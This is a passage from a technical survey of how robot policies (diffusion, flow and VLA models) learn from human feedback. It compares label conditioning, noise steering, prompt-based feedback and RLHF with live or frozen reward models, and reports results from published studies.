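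On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, this raised π0's average success from 57.6% to 92.0% and π0.5's from 77.1% to 94.0%. By default, the only feedback is one success or failure label per attempt, so the results show that yes-or-no labels can be enough to improve a large flow policy substantially. But the simulator provided the labels, and it can check far more attempts than a person could watch and applies the same criteria every time.

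When a teacher corrects a robot, the rejected action can also show how closely the robot needs to copy the correction. Li and colleagues accept any action whose distance from the correction is within a set fraction of the gap between the correction and what the robot was doing. If the fraction is one half and the teacher moved the gripper 10 cm, any position within 5 cm of the teacher's is acceptable, while for a 1 cm correction the limit is 0.5 cm. The diffusion policy then trains on samples from this acceptable region, starting from movements it already tends to make, and later corrections narrow the region. This method also requires no probabilities, and Li and colleagues found that it helped most when the corrections were noisy.

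## Can feedback steer a robot without pushing probabilities up and down?

Most of the methods in the previous section calculate how strongly to push an action's probability up or down, which is awkward for diffusion and flow policies. Three approaches avoid this problem. A designer can train the policy on behaviour labelled good or bad, then ask it for good behaviour. The designer can also leave the policy unchanged and train a smaller network to choose the random noise fed into it. If a language model generates the robot's behaviour, the designer can put the feedback in its prompt. The approaches differ in how much of the feedback remains after the session and how easily someone can remove it later.

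### Asking for "good"

In label conditioning, the network takes the teacher's feedback as an extra input. It trains on every grasp the robot made, each tagged "good" or "bad", and learns which grasps go with which tag. At run time, the tag is always "good". This method keeps the ordinary imitation loss, as does copying only the approved attempts, but it can also use the failures.

Bayes' rule gives the policy that results from asking for "good":

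$$\pi(a\mid\text{good}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,P(\text{good}\mid a)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is how often the robot made grasp $a$ while collecting the data. Suppose the teacher approves 90% of handle grasps, 30% of rim grasps and 40% of body grasps, perhaps because a handle grasp sometimes spills the coffee and a careful rim grasp is sometimes acceptable. The teacher approves 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.45 of all grasps, so the handle's new probability is 0.18/0.45, or 0.40.

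That doubles the chance of a handle grasp, but the robot still chooses another grasp 60% of the time. To push it further, the designer can raise the approval rate to a power $w$, called the guidance exponent:

$$\pi_w(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,P(\text{good}\mid a)^w$$

| | Handle | Rim | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (feedback ignored) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| w = 1 (plain request for "good") | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
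| w = 2 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| w = 3 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

This is the same target as in the previous section, with $\log P(\text{good}\mid a)$ as the reward and $w$ in place of $1/\beta$. Unlike β, which has to be fixed before training, $w$ can be changed afterwards.

A diffusion or flow policy applies the exponent without calculating any of these probabilities. At each step from noise to movement, the network makes one prediction with the "good" label and one with no label, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

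$$v = v_{\text{none}} + w\,(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{none}})$$

If the velocity is 2.0 without the label and 2.6 with it, an exponent of 2 doubles the difference and gives 3.2. Training hides the label at random so that the network learns both predictions. Image generators use the same technique, called classifier-free guidance. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) brought it to policy learning under the name CFGRL. The paper proves that the new policy is at least as good as the old one if the chance of a "good" label rises with the advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average). The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, which real systems don't have.

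With $w = 1$, the target is the mix of grasps that the teacher approved, so copying only the approved attempts would have the same target. The failed attempts can still help the network learn how to move the arm. With a larger $w$, they also affect the result directly, because the sampler uses the difference between approved behaviour and behaviour in general.

The exponent should make no difference if the labels are clear-cut. When the teacher approves every handle grasp and nothing else, the approval rates are 1 and 0, and raising them to a power doesn't change them. Frans and colleagues used clear-cut labels in one set of experiments, tagging an action "good" whenever its estimated advantage was zero or more. Changing $w$ still improved performance, which their theory doesn't predict.

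These experiments were all simulated, and the advantages came from task rewards, not from people. CFGRL scored higher than a diffusion version of advantage-weighted regression (AWR) on 14 of 17 tasks, lower on two and the same on one. AWR imitates all the recorded actions but gives better ones more weight, and it must be retrained for each setting of that weight. With CFGRL, Frans and colleagues could try several exponents on a single trained network.

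### From success marks to "Advantage: positive"

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied label conditioning to a VLA at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, uses two human signals, success marks at the end of attempts and interventions. Nobody praised or criticised individual movements. One round works like this:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the researchers combine into one label, success or failure. In some attempts, an operator also watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
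2. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. For attempts that ended in failure, it learns to give a very poor value instead.
3. Software uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action, and tags the action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
4. The VLA trains on all the data, with the tag as part of its text input. At run time, the tag is "Advantage: positive".

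Steps 2 and 3 solve the credit assignment problem. Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt needs another 500 steps. Fifty steps later, which is one second on this robot, it predicts 430. The robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the prediction had fallen only to 470, the advantage would be −20. A single success mark for a whole attempt can therefore produce a separate label for each moment, and a mistake can count as negative even in an attempt that succeeded.

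An advantage above zero isn't always enough for a positive tag. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they raised the threshold until only about 10% did. A positive tag then meant "among the fastest", whereas the original success marks didn't separate fast attempts from slow ones.

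Corrections are an exception, because RECAP always tags them as positive. This assumes the operator's actions are good, so even a clumsy correction is treated as a good example. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't correct subtle qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

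They also use the guidance exponent sparingly. Training hides the tag 30% of the time, which makes guidance possible, but the default exponent is 1. High exponents pushed movements towards the limits of what the robot had learned and could make them too aggressive. They found it easier to get good results by setting a stricter threshold for "positive", and combined this with exponents of 1.5 to 2.5 where useful.

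### Laundry, espresso and boxes

The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which rewards both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policies with a version of the same model that the researchers had fine-tuned only on demonstrations of each task:

| Task | Data collected on the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up by about 50% |
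| Fold diverse laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble and stack boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Throughput about doubled, after a drop in the first round |

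The robot's final success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. It also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These results on long, messy tasks are strong evidence that success marks and corrections can improve a large flow policy in practical use. But the method needed hundreds of attempts per task, far more than a household could be expected to supervise.

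To test whether the labels themselves mattered, the researchers trained policies on the same T-shirt data with AWR and with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update. Neither came close to RECAP's throughput, and both struggled to improve on the starting model. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on its updates, and then it learned little. The comparison with AWR is more informative, because PPO normally relies on fresh attempts after every few updates and here had to learn from stored ones.

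Label conditioning doesn't beat every alternative, as the *FlowPRO* experiments showed.

Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove one specific fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning alone, without interventions. But their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same experiment, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones, so it is uncertain whether success marks alone would have removed the fault.

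Other groups have since adopted the method. *SOP* (2026) runs it on several tasks at once and sends new parameters to the robots every 25 training steps, whereas the original retrained in large batches. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) generates one movement with the "positive" tag and one without it, both from the same noise, and applies the guidance exponent to the finished movements instead of at every generation step. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses a one-round version of the method as a comparison. *RePO-VLA* (2026) used an open-source reproduction because the original code and trained models were unavailable when it was submitted.

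After a RECAP session, the feedback stays in the VLA's weights. Leaving out the tag doesn't restore the old policy, because the network now imitates a mixture of everything it has seen, including the new attempts. The team could undo a particular judgement by deleting or relabelling the attempt and retraining both the value function and the policy, though this is slow. This would work because each round starts again from the pre-trained model and uses all the data collected so far.

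### Choosing the starting noise

Once a flow policy has its starting noise, the movement is fixed. Diffusion policies can work this way too, if the sampler adds no further noise. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to choose the starting noise instead of drawing it at random, and leaves the policy frozen.

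Suppose the mug policy starts from a single random number drawn from a standard bell curve. Numbers below −0.84 lead to a handle grasp, numbers between −0.84 and 0.52 to a rim grasp, and higher numbers to a body grasp. Random draws then produce the familiar probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. A noise network that learns to output −1.5 will get a handle grasp every time. The real problem is much larger because π0 starts each movement from 1,600 random numbers.

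The method, DSRL, finds good noise by trial and error, using ordinary reinforcement learning with the choice of noise as the robot's action. The frozen policy turns the noise into a movement, and the algorithm receives a 1 if the robot succeeds at the task and a 0 if it fails. Since many noises produce the same movement, one version of DSRL first learns the value of each movement and then transfers it to every noise that produces that movement. In one simulated task, this version needed about half as much experience.

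Wagenmaker and colleagues tested DSRL on a real robot, starting with a policy trained on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. The policy succeeded in 2 of 10 trials at first, and in 9 of 10 after about 40 practice attempts with DSRL. A method that used the same demonstrations to train a new policy by reinforcement learning never succeeded, even when a person intervened to help. DSRL also raised π0's success at turning on a toaster from 5 to 18 out of 20 after 80 attempts. π0's success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 to 19 out of 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

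DSRL needs no access to the policy's weights, so it could adapt a commercial model that a company offers only over the internet. But the frozen policy must already be capable of the right behaviour. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this with simulated policies trained on data from good, adequate and poor operators. DSRL performed worse only with the poor operators' data, and even then it worked as long as the policy sometimes did something useful. If a policy normally produces a certain grasp once in a thousand attempts, the noise network may be able to learn to supply noise that produces it every time.

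*OGPO* (2026) fine-tunes the whole policy instead, and includes a strengthened version of DSRL for comparison. This version tries several noises, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and learns to imitate the noises that led to past successes.

### Turning a correction into noise

Finding the right noise by trial and error is slower than having a person show the robot what to do. The person supplies a movement, but the noise network needs noise, so *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the frozen policy backwards from each correction to find the noise that would have produced it.

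A forward step of a flow policy is $x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,v(x_k)$. Reversing the step means finding $x_k$ from $x_{k+1}$, but this requires the velocity at $x_k$, which is still unknown. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess for $x_k$, calculates $x_{k+1} - \Delta t\,v(x_k)$, and uses the result as its next guess.

Suppose the velocity is $v(x) = 2x$, the step size is 0.1 and the later value is 1.2. The correct earlier value is 1.0, because 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.2. Starting with a guess of 1.2, the algorithm gets 0.96, then 1.008, 0.9984, 1.0003 and 0.9999. FlowDAgger repeats this calculation five times for every step. When the researchers stopped after the first guess, the resulting noise network succeeded on 59% of attempts at a simulated assembly task, below the frozen policy's 64%. With five repetitions, it succeeded on 87%.

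The noise network then learns to output the recovered noise in similar situations. Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the noise that produced the robot's own successful attempts, so that the network doesn't change behaviour that already works.

On a simulated lifting task, the frozen policy succeeded about 48% of the time. FlowDAgger, learning from corrections, reached about 97% within 25 extra episodes, while DSRL, learning from task reward, levelled off at around 80% over 50. Each method had only one training run, with 15 trials at each measurement, so the exact gap is uncertain. The comparison also favours FlowDAgger because a correction shows the robot what to do, which a success signal doesn't.

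A larger test used π0.5 on 12 simulated tasks, with three training runs each and 50 extra episodes for every method:

| Method | What it learned from | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | Nothing further | 53% |
| DSRL | Task reward | 55% |
| Added a learned adjustment to each movement | Corrections | 64% |
| Trained a small set of added weights | Corrections | 68% |
| Fine-tuned the whole model | Demonstrations | 71% |
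| FlowDAgger | Corrections | 78% |

Three of these methods learned from corrections, so the differences between them come from where they applied the corrections, not from how much information they had. DSRL barely improved on the frozen policy, which suggests that 50 success marks are often too few to search for good noise. Its successes on real robots each involved a single task and, in most cases, more practice.

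Murray and colleagues also tried eight tasks on real robots, with 5 to 20 episodes of human intervention per task and 30 test trials. Success averaged 48% for the frozen policies, 65% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% with FlowDAgger. Packing a toolbox improved most, from 13% to 80% after ten corrections. Fine-tuning did better than FlowDAgger at stacking Jenga blocks and equally well at pushing buttons.

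Freezing the policy protects its other skills better than fine-tuning does, but not completely. The researchers adapted π0.5 to a hammering task and then tested it on five tasks it had almost mastered. Its average success on those tasks fell from 96% to 88% with FlowDAgger and to 2% with full fine-tuning. Most of FlowDAgger's loss came from a pushing task, where success dropped from 96% to 56%. The frozen model still had the original skill, but the noise network produced poor outputs in a situation it had never been trained on.

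This kind of damage is easy to undo. DSRL and FlowDAgger store the feedback in the noise network, so switching that network off restores the original policy exactly. An owner could also keep a separate noise network for each task or person. Removing the influence of one correction still requires retraining the noise network, but that network is small.

Steering can also leave the policy unchanged. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person guide a robot by sketching a path on the camera image, marking a point or giving a rough direction. One model turns this input into a draft movement, and the frozen policy refines the draft by adding noise and then removing it. The person's influence fades over the next few movements. This is guidance rather than feedback, and its effect lasts only if someone later retrains the policy on the steered attempts. After two or three rounds of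 such retraining, π0.5's average success across three tasks rose by 15.5%.

### Feedback in the prompt

The phrase "Advantage: positive" affects what π∗0.6 does only because training linked it to certain movements. A large language model can already interpret a sentence such as "move your arms less". If the language model writes the code for the robot's movements, a person can change the robot's behaviour by adding that sentence to the prompt.

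*Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues, 2024) describes GenEM, a system built on a frozen copy of GPT-4. Given an instruction such as to acknowledge a passerby, GPT-4 first describes how a human would do it, then turns the description into a procedure for the robot, and finally writes the code. A person can respond with a comment such as "when you first see the person, nod at them". GPT-4 then decides whether to rewrite the procedure or just the code. In most of this feedback, the person tells the robot what to do instead, so it is closer to a correction than to "good" or "bad".

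In the first of two studies, one person who knew the robot but had no experience of designing social behaviour gave up to ten rounds of feedback on each of ten behaviours. Thirty other people then watched videos of three versions of each behaviour: one from GenEM without feedback, one from GenEM with feedback, and one by a professional animator. They rated how competent each behaviour looked and how easy it was to understand. The version with feedback was rated higher than the animator's on two behaviours, lower on two, and not significantly differently on the other six. Feedback significantly changed the ratings of only one behaviour.

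The second study had 24 participants, and an experimenter gave the feedback and tried to match the animator's versions. This time, feedback significantly improved two of the ten behaviours and made none significantly worse. The researchers excluded one incomplete response from each study. Together, the studies give little evidence that the feedback made the robot look better to strangers. But one person had shaped the behaviours to their own taste, and neither study measured whether that person was happier with the result.

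GPT-4 usually made the requested change. In a separate test with three behaviours, Mahadevan and colleagues asked it to add an action, swap the order of actions, repeat actions or stop using one of the robot's abilities, and it succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts. Taking away an ability caused the most trouble, because GPT-4 sometimes replaced it with a function that didn't exist.

GenEM can save the code for a finished behaviour in a library and use it to build others, and anyone who can read the code can edit or delete it. But GenEM has no way of learning someone's tastes from feedback over time, so a person who has asked for a nod in one behaviour may have to ask again in the next.

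### Five rounds with Pepper

In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) collected evaluative feedback in the strict sense. GPT-4.1 wrote code for the gestures that Pepper, a humanoid robot, makes while speaking. The researchers filmed Pepper saying 50 fixed phrases, such as greetings and apologies, and showed the videos to 250 people online in five rounds of 50. Each participant watched 20 videos, rated the gestures from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add a comment. Each round produced 1,000 sets of ratings.

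After each of the first four rounds, the Pepper system added a summary of the ratings and comments to the prompt, next to the phrase and code they referred to. Each time, it also turned the ratings into pairs of better and worse gestures and used them to fine-tune GPT-4.1 with DPO through OpenAI's interface. Because this fine-tuning changed the model's weights, the system was only partly an example of feedback through prompts.

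Ratings in the fifth round were significantly higher than in the first on all three measures and for all five types of phrase. The improvements were moderate. The relevance of the gestures for encouraging phrases rose from 2.00 to 2.78, while the largest gain in expressiveness was 0.32 points. Only about half of the final ratings were above 3. The biggest jump came in the second round, after which ratings slipped and then partly recovered. The gestures changed as follows:

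| Round | What Pepper did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Repeatedly raised its arms and opened its hands |
| 2 | Largely stopped moving its arms, after comments that discouraged arm movements |
| 3 | Often nodded instead of using its whole body |
| 4 | Moved its arms more slowly, and began bending forward to apologise |
| 5 | Reused gestures from earlier rounds, with less variety |

A language model can interpret comments very literally. In the second round, the model used almost no arm movements because some viewers had disliked particular ones.

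To test the two uses of feedback separately, the researchers compared the full system with one that had only the prompt history and one that had only the fine-tuning. The prompt history accounted for most of the improvement, even with the original GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning helped mainly with relevance and fluidity. Without the history, the fine-tuned model used the same four or five gestures for every type of phrase. The original model with the history made gestures similar to those of the full system, and occasionally new ones, though they were less fluid. For a robot that many people will teach, that slight loss of fluidity may be worth accepting to have feedback that anyone can read and delete.

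In the full system, deleting feedback is harder. Someone could remove a comment from the prompt, but the ratings that came with it have also shaped the weights. Each round of fine-tuning built on the previous one, so going back to an earlier version would discard everything the model had learned since. Clearing the whole prompt history wouldn't bring back the original Pepper either, because the fine-tuned model would remain, with its four or five gestures.

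## How does live feedback differ from a reward model trained on stored comparisons?

The people who rated Pepper's gestures watched recordings, and the language model learned from their stored answers. Chatbot developers use a similar method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people usually give all their answers before the model trains. A live teacher sees the robot change in response to the answers and can react to the change.

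### From comparisons to a reward

In the standard pipeline, people watch pairs of recorded attempts and say which one in each pair they prefer. A reward model learns scores that predict their answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, using those scores as the reward.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ as

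$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

where $R$ is the total score of an attempt and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. Chess ratings follow the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose people prefer a handle grasp to a body grasp nine times in ten, and a body grasp to a rim grasp four times in five. The odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the gaps between the scores are log 9 and log 4. If the rim scores 0, the body scores 1.39 and the handle 3.58. The model also predicts that people would choose the handle over the rim at odds of 36 to 1, though nobody compared the two. Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 10 to all three would leave every prediction unchanged. Using these scores as rewards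 in the earlier formula for the best policy close to the reference, with β = 1, raises the probability of a handle grasp from 0.20 to 0.81 and lowers the body to 0.13 and the rim to 0.06.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. People, mostly contractors, compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. The researchers themselves taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

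### DPO: the same pairs without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that did badly without restraint in the *FlowPRO* experiments, removes the second step. It uses the implicit reward from earlier, $r(a) = \beta\log[\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)] + \beta\log Z$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both actions, so it cancels:

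$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

DPO adjusts the policy itself until this formula predicts the stored answers. Suppose a handle grasp beat a rim grasp in one stored pair, and β = 1. At the start, both log ratios are zero, so the predicted probability that the handle grasp wins is 0.5. If training doubles the policy's probability of the handle grasp to 0.40 and halves that of the rim grasp to 0.25, the prediction rises to 0.8. The pair's update is weighted by one minus the prediction, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

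This saves a lot of machinery, but *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that DPO still assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A person who prefers the handle to the body, the body to the rim and the rim to the handle doesn't fit it, because no set of scores can go round in a circle. DPO also learns only from behaviour that is already in the data. As *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains, a policy trained with a reward model produces new behaviour during training and gets a score for it. (KTO, described earlier, drops the need for pairs but can use stored labels too.)

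### Live against frozen

Live teaching can also use a reward model, such as TAMER's $\hat H$, which predicts the teacher's feedback for each action. The more important difference is whether people keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

| | People answer throughout training | People answered before training |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm fits a model of the judge | TAMER; Christiano and colleagues | RLHF with a frozen reward model |
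| Algorithm trains the policy directly | COACH | DPO on stored pairs |

According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems use a reward model trained on stored comparisons. GUIDE starts with live feedback and switches to a learned reward model partway through. In the data that Ji and Chen used, each person gave live scores for 5 or 10 minutes, and a frozen model of those scores then guided the game-playing agent for another 15 or 50 minutes.

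On-policy feedback is about the behaviour of the policy being trained, while stored comparisons are usually about an older policy, another robot or a person. Suppose people compared mug grasps when the robot was slow and seldom reached the handle. After some training, it grabs the handle so fast that the coffee spills. A live teacher sees the spill, but a frozen reward model can only extrapolate how bad it is from clips in which nothing spilled.

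*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains mathematically why live feedback has an advantage. If each batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best one, so its next attempts include more of the best policy's behaviour and the next update has a smaller error. The paper also proves a minimum number of comparisons for any learner whose data all come from the starting policy, and this number can be exponentially larger than the number needed with live feedback.

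Live feedback still covers only what the learner produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes. If the robot never grasps the handle, people cannot approve or disapprove of that grasp, but a stored collection may contain handle grasps that somebody demonstrated.

### A strict teacher and a lenient one

Suppose two teachers agree that a handle grasp is worth 10, a body grasp 6 and a rim grasp 2. The lenient teacher says "good" to any grasp worth at least 1, and the strict teacher only to grasps worth at least 8.

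| What the teacher judges | Lenient teacher | Strict teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | Good | Good |
| Body | Good | Bad |
| Rim | Good | Bad |
| Handle against body | Handle | Handle |
| Body against rim | Body | Body |

The lenient teacher's "good" doesn't show which grasp to choose, and the strict teacher's answers don't distinguish the body from the rim. The two teachers' comparisons are identical and give the full ranking. If a teacher adds a bonus $b$ for effort to every attempt, the comparison depends on $(q_A + b) - (q_B + b)$, where $q$ is the quality of the attempt, so the bonus cancels. A single "good" depends on $q + b$, and the algorithm can't separate $b$ from $q$.

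But comparisons also omit part of what "bad" tells the robot, namely that an attempt is unacceptable. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person who compares two poor attempts can at best call them equal. In the mug example, someone who sees a rim grasp and a body grasp picks the body grasp, and the robot can't tell from that choice that both are unacceptable.

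Cancelling the bonus also requires the teacher to judge both attempts by the same standard. Earlier experiments showed that people's standards change as a learner improves, and sometimes the criterion changes too. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare recordings of a real arm folding shorts. In the early rounds, the annotator looked at whether each fold happened at all, and once folding was reliable, at wrinkles and alignment. A reward model trained only on the first round would have learned little about wrinkles.

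Kharyal and colleagues change the rating scale as the robot improves. Their method, R4, starts with several grades of poor behaviour, then merges them into one "low quality" class and adds new classes at the top. At each training step, the reward model scores one attempt from every class, and the loss penalises it for putting them in the wrong order. The ratings therefore work much like comparisons, but the rater watches one attempt at a time. In simulated locomotion tasks, R4 matched or beat earlier methods that learn from ratings or comparisons.

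### Which moment, and how many answers?

Live feedback arrives after the movement it refers to, so TAMER and COACH have to estimate which movement the teacher meant. With stored comparisons, the record shows exactly which clips the person watched, but not which part of a clip decided their preference. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the total predicted reward for each clip, so many ways of dividing that total across the clip fit the preferences equally well.

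In a table-setting task studied by Torne and colleagues, a reward model trained on overall comparisons gave a large burst of reward near the end of an attempt, when the robot had completed nothing important. When annotators instead compared the same attempts on named criteria, the rewards appeared around when the robot placed the plates, cup and cutlery. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to divide credit within a clip, giving more weight to the moments that closely resemble something an expert did.

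Shorter clips also narrow down which moment a person is judging, but Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have needed many more comparisons to give the same result. People also took a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip.

The amount of human feedback needed depends so much on the task that totals are hard to compare. COACH's teacher needed only minutes per behaviour, while RLHF for language models may use hundreds of thousands of comparisons. A reward model can apply what it learns from each human judgment to behaviour that no one has judged. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. They could not have judged everything, since some of the games required thousands of hours of play.

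### What happens without fresh questions?

Christiano and colleagues also tested a frozen reward model. Normally, people compared clips of the latest behaviour throughout training, but in this test all the comparisons came from the beginning. A program used the true reward to make 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each game.

The frozen reward model did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Human mistakes can't explain this, because a program judged the clips without error. The early clips showed only part of what mattered, and the agent maximised that part. The test probably exaggerates the problem for today's robots, because its agents started with random behaviour. A policy that can already grasp a mug produces more useful clips from the start.

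Later studies with language and image models have mostly found the same advantage for fresh data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters using DPO. They varied only how often the pairs came from an updated copy of the model. A frozen reward model ranked the answers in every case, and GPT-4 judged the final results:

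| Source of the training pairs | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Starting model only | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Copy refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Copy refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7% | 58.5 |
| Current model at every update | 83.1% | 62.8 |

The judge never changed, so the improvement came entirely from judging the model's current behaviour. Refreshing the copy every 10 updates worked almost as well as refreshing it after every update. On a set of mathematics problems, refreshing it only every 100 updates still gave 58.9% accuracy, compared with 53.7% when the pairs came from the starting model. This is encouraging for robots because a person could judge attempts in occasional batches instead of watching constantly.

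Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model too. For each prompt, their language model wrote 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer a person would prefer in each pair, and the system asked about the pair on which the predictions disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this matched a standard frozen pipeline trained on 200,000. The tenfold saving comes from both the fresh data and the careful choice of questions. The judge was a large reward model trained on human feedback, and real people may be less consistent. (The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving with a million choices is an extrapolation.)

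The same pattern appears in diffusion models, which are closer to many robot policies. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared DPO on fresh and stored pairs of images, scoring each version by how often its images beat the original model's. Training on fresh pairs scored higher on all five measures, by 3 to 19 percentage points. But plain imitation worked much better with the stored images, because the preferred ones were better than anything the model was producing. Stored examples can be more useful than fresh ones when the model still performs poorly.

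Better coverage may not fully explain the advantage of fresh data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the stored data could explain that advantage alone. Models trained on stored pairs became better at picking the preferred answer from a pair but worse at writing good answers.

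A judge that is never updated can also be less reliable on fresh behaviour. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label pairs for a larger one. This worked consistently better on stored pairs, which resembled the small model's training data, than on fresh ones. The paper suggests that such a judge needs continual updates as the policy changes. None of these comparisons used a robot or a live human judge, so the size of the advantage for someone teaching a robot at home is unknown.

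### The case for stored answers

Each new live judgement of a physical robot requires a new attempt, which may break something or hurt someone. By contrast, a person can compare two recordings of a robot pushing through a crowd without anyone repeating the event. *SPLC* (2026), which concerns robots that navigate among pedestrians, uses stored preferences partly because continually questioning people is costly. It also generates the preference labels automatically from written criteria, so nobody has to compare the recordings.

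Stored answers can also cover far more behaviour than one teacher could watch. Robometer, a reward model trained partly on comparisons, draws on data from more than a million robot attempts across 21 platforms. Developers can check a stored collection, correct or delete suspicious answers, and train two algorithms on exactly the same data. A live experiment is harder to repeat, because what the teacher does next depends on how the robot responds.

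Several people can judge the same stored attempt. Ji and Chen had reward models of 50 people vote on pairs of clips, and labelled each pair between 0 and 1 according to how far the models agreed. In two of the three games, agents trained on these votes did better than agents trained on an expert-designed reward. Pooling everyone's answers into one model worked less well in those games, probably because people gave conflicting scores to similar behaviour.

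Stored comparisons from people can also work nearly as well as error-free ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its method on seven simulated data sets. The average score was 75.5 with comparisons from people and 78.6 with comparisons from an error-free program. Most of that gap came from two walking tasks, and scores in the four robot-arm tasks were about the same with either source.

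### What frozen reward models get right

Many robot reward models now come ready-made, so a developer can use one without collecting comparisons. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 methods and tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Nineteen of the evaluators were specialised reward models, and most of the others were general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol. Some of the specialised models learned from comparisons, and others from success labels or the order of frames in demonstrations.

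The best evaluators were good at ranking finished attempts. When attempts at the same task ended at different stages of completion, three evaluators gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random tenth.

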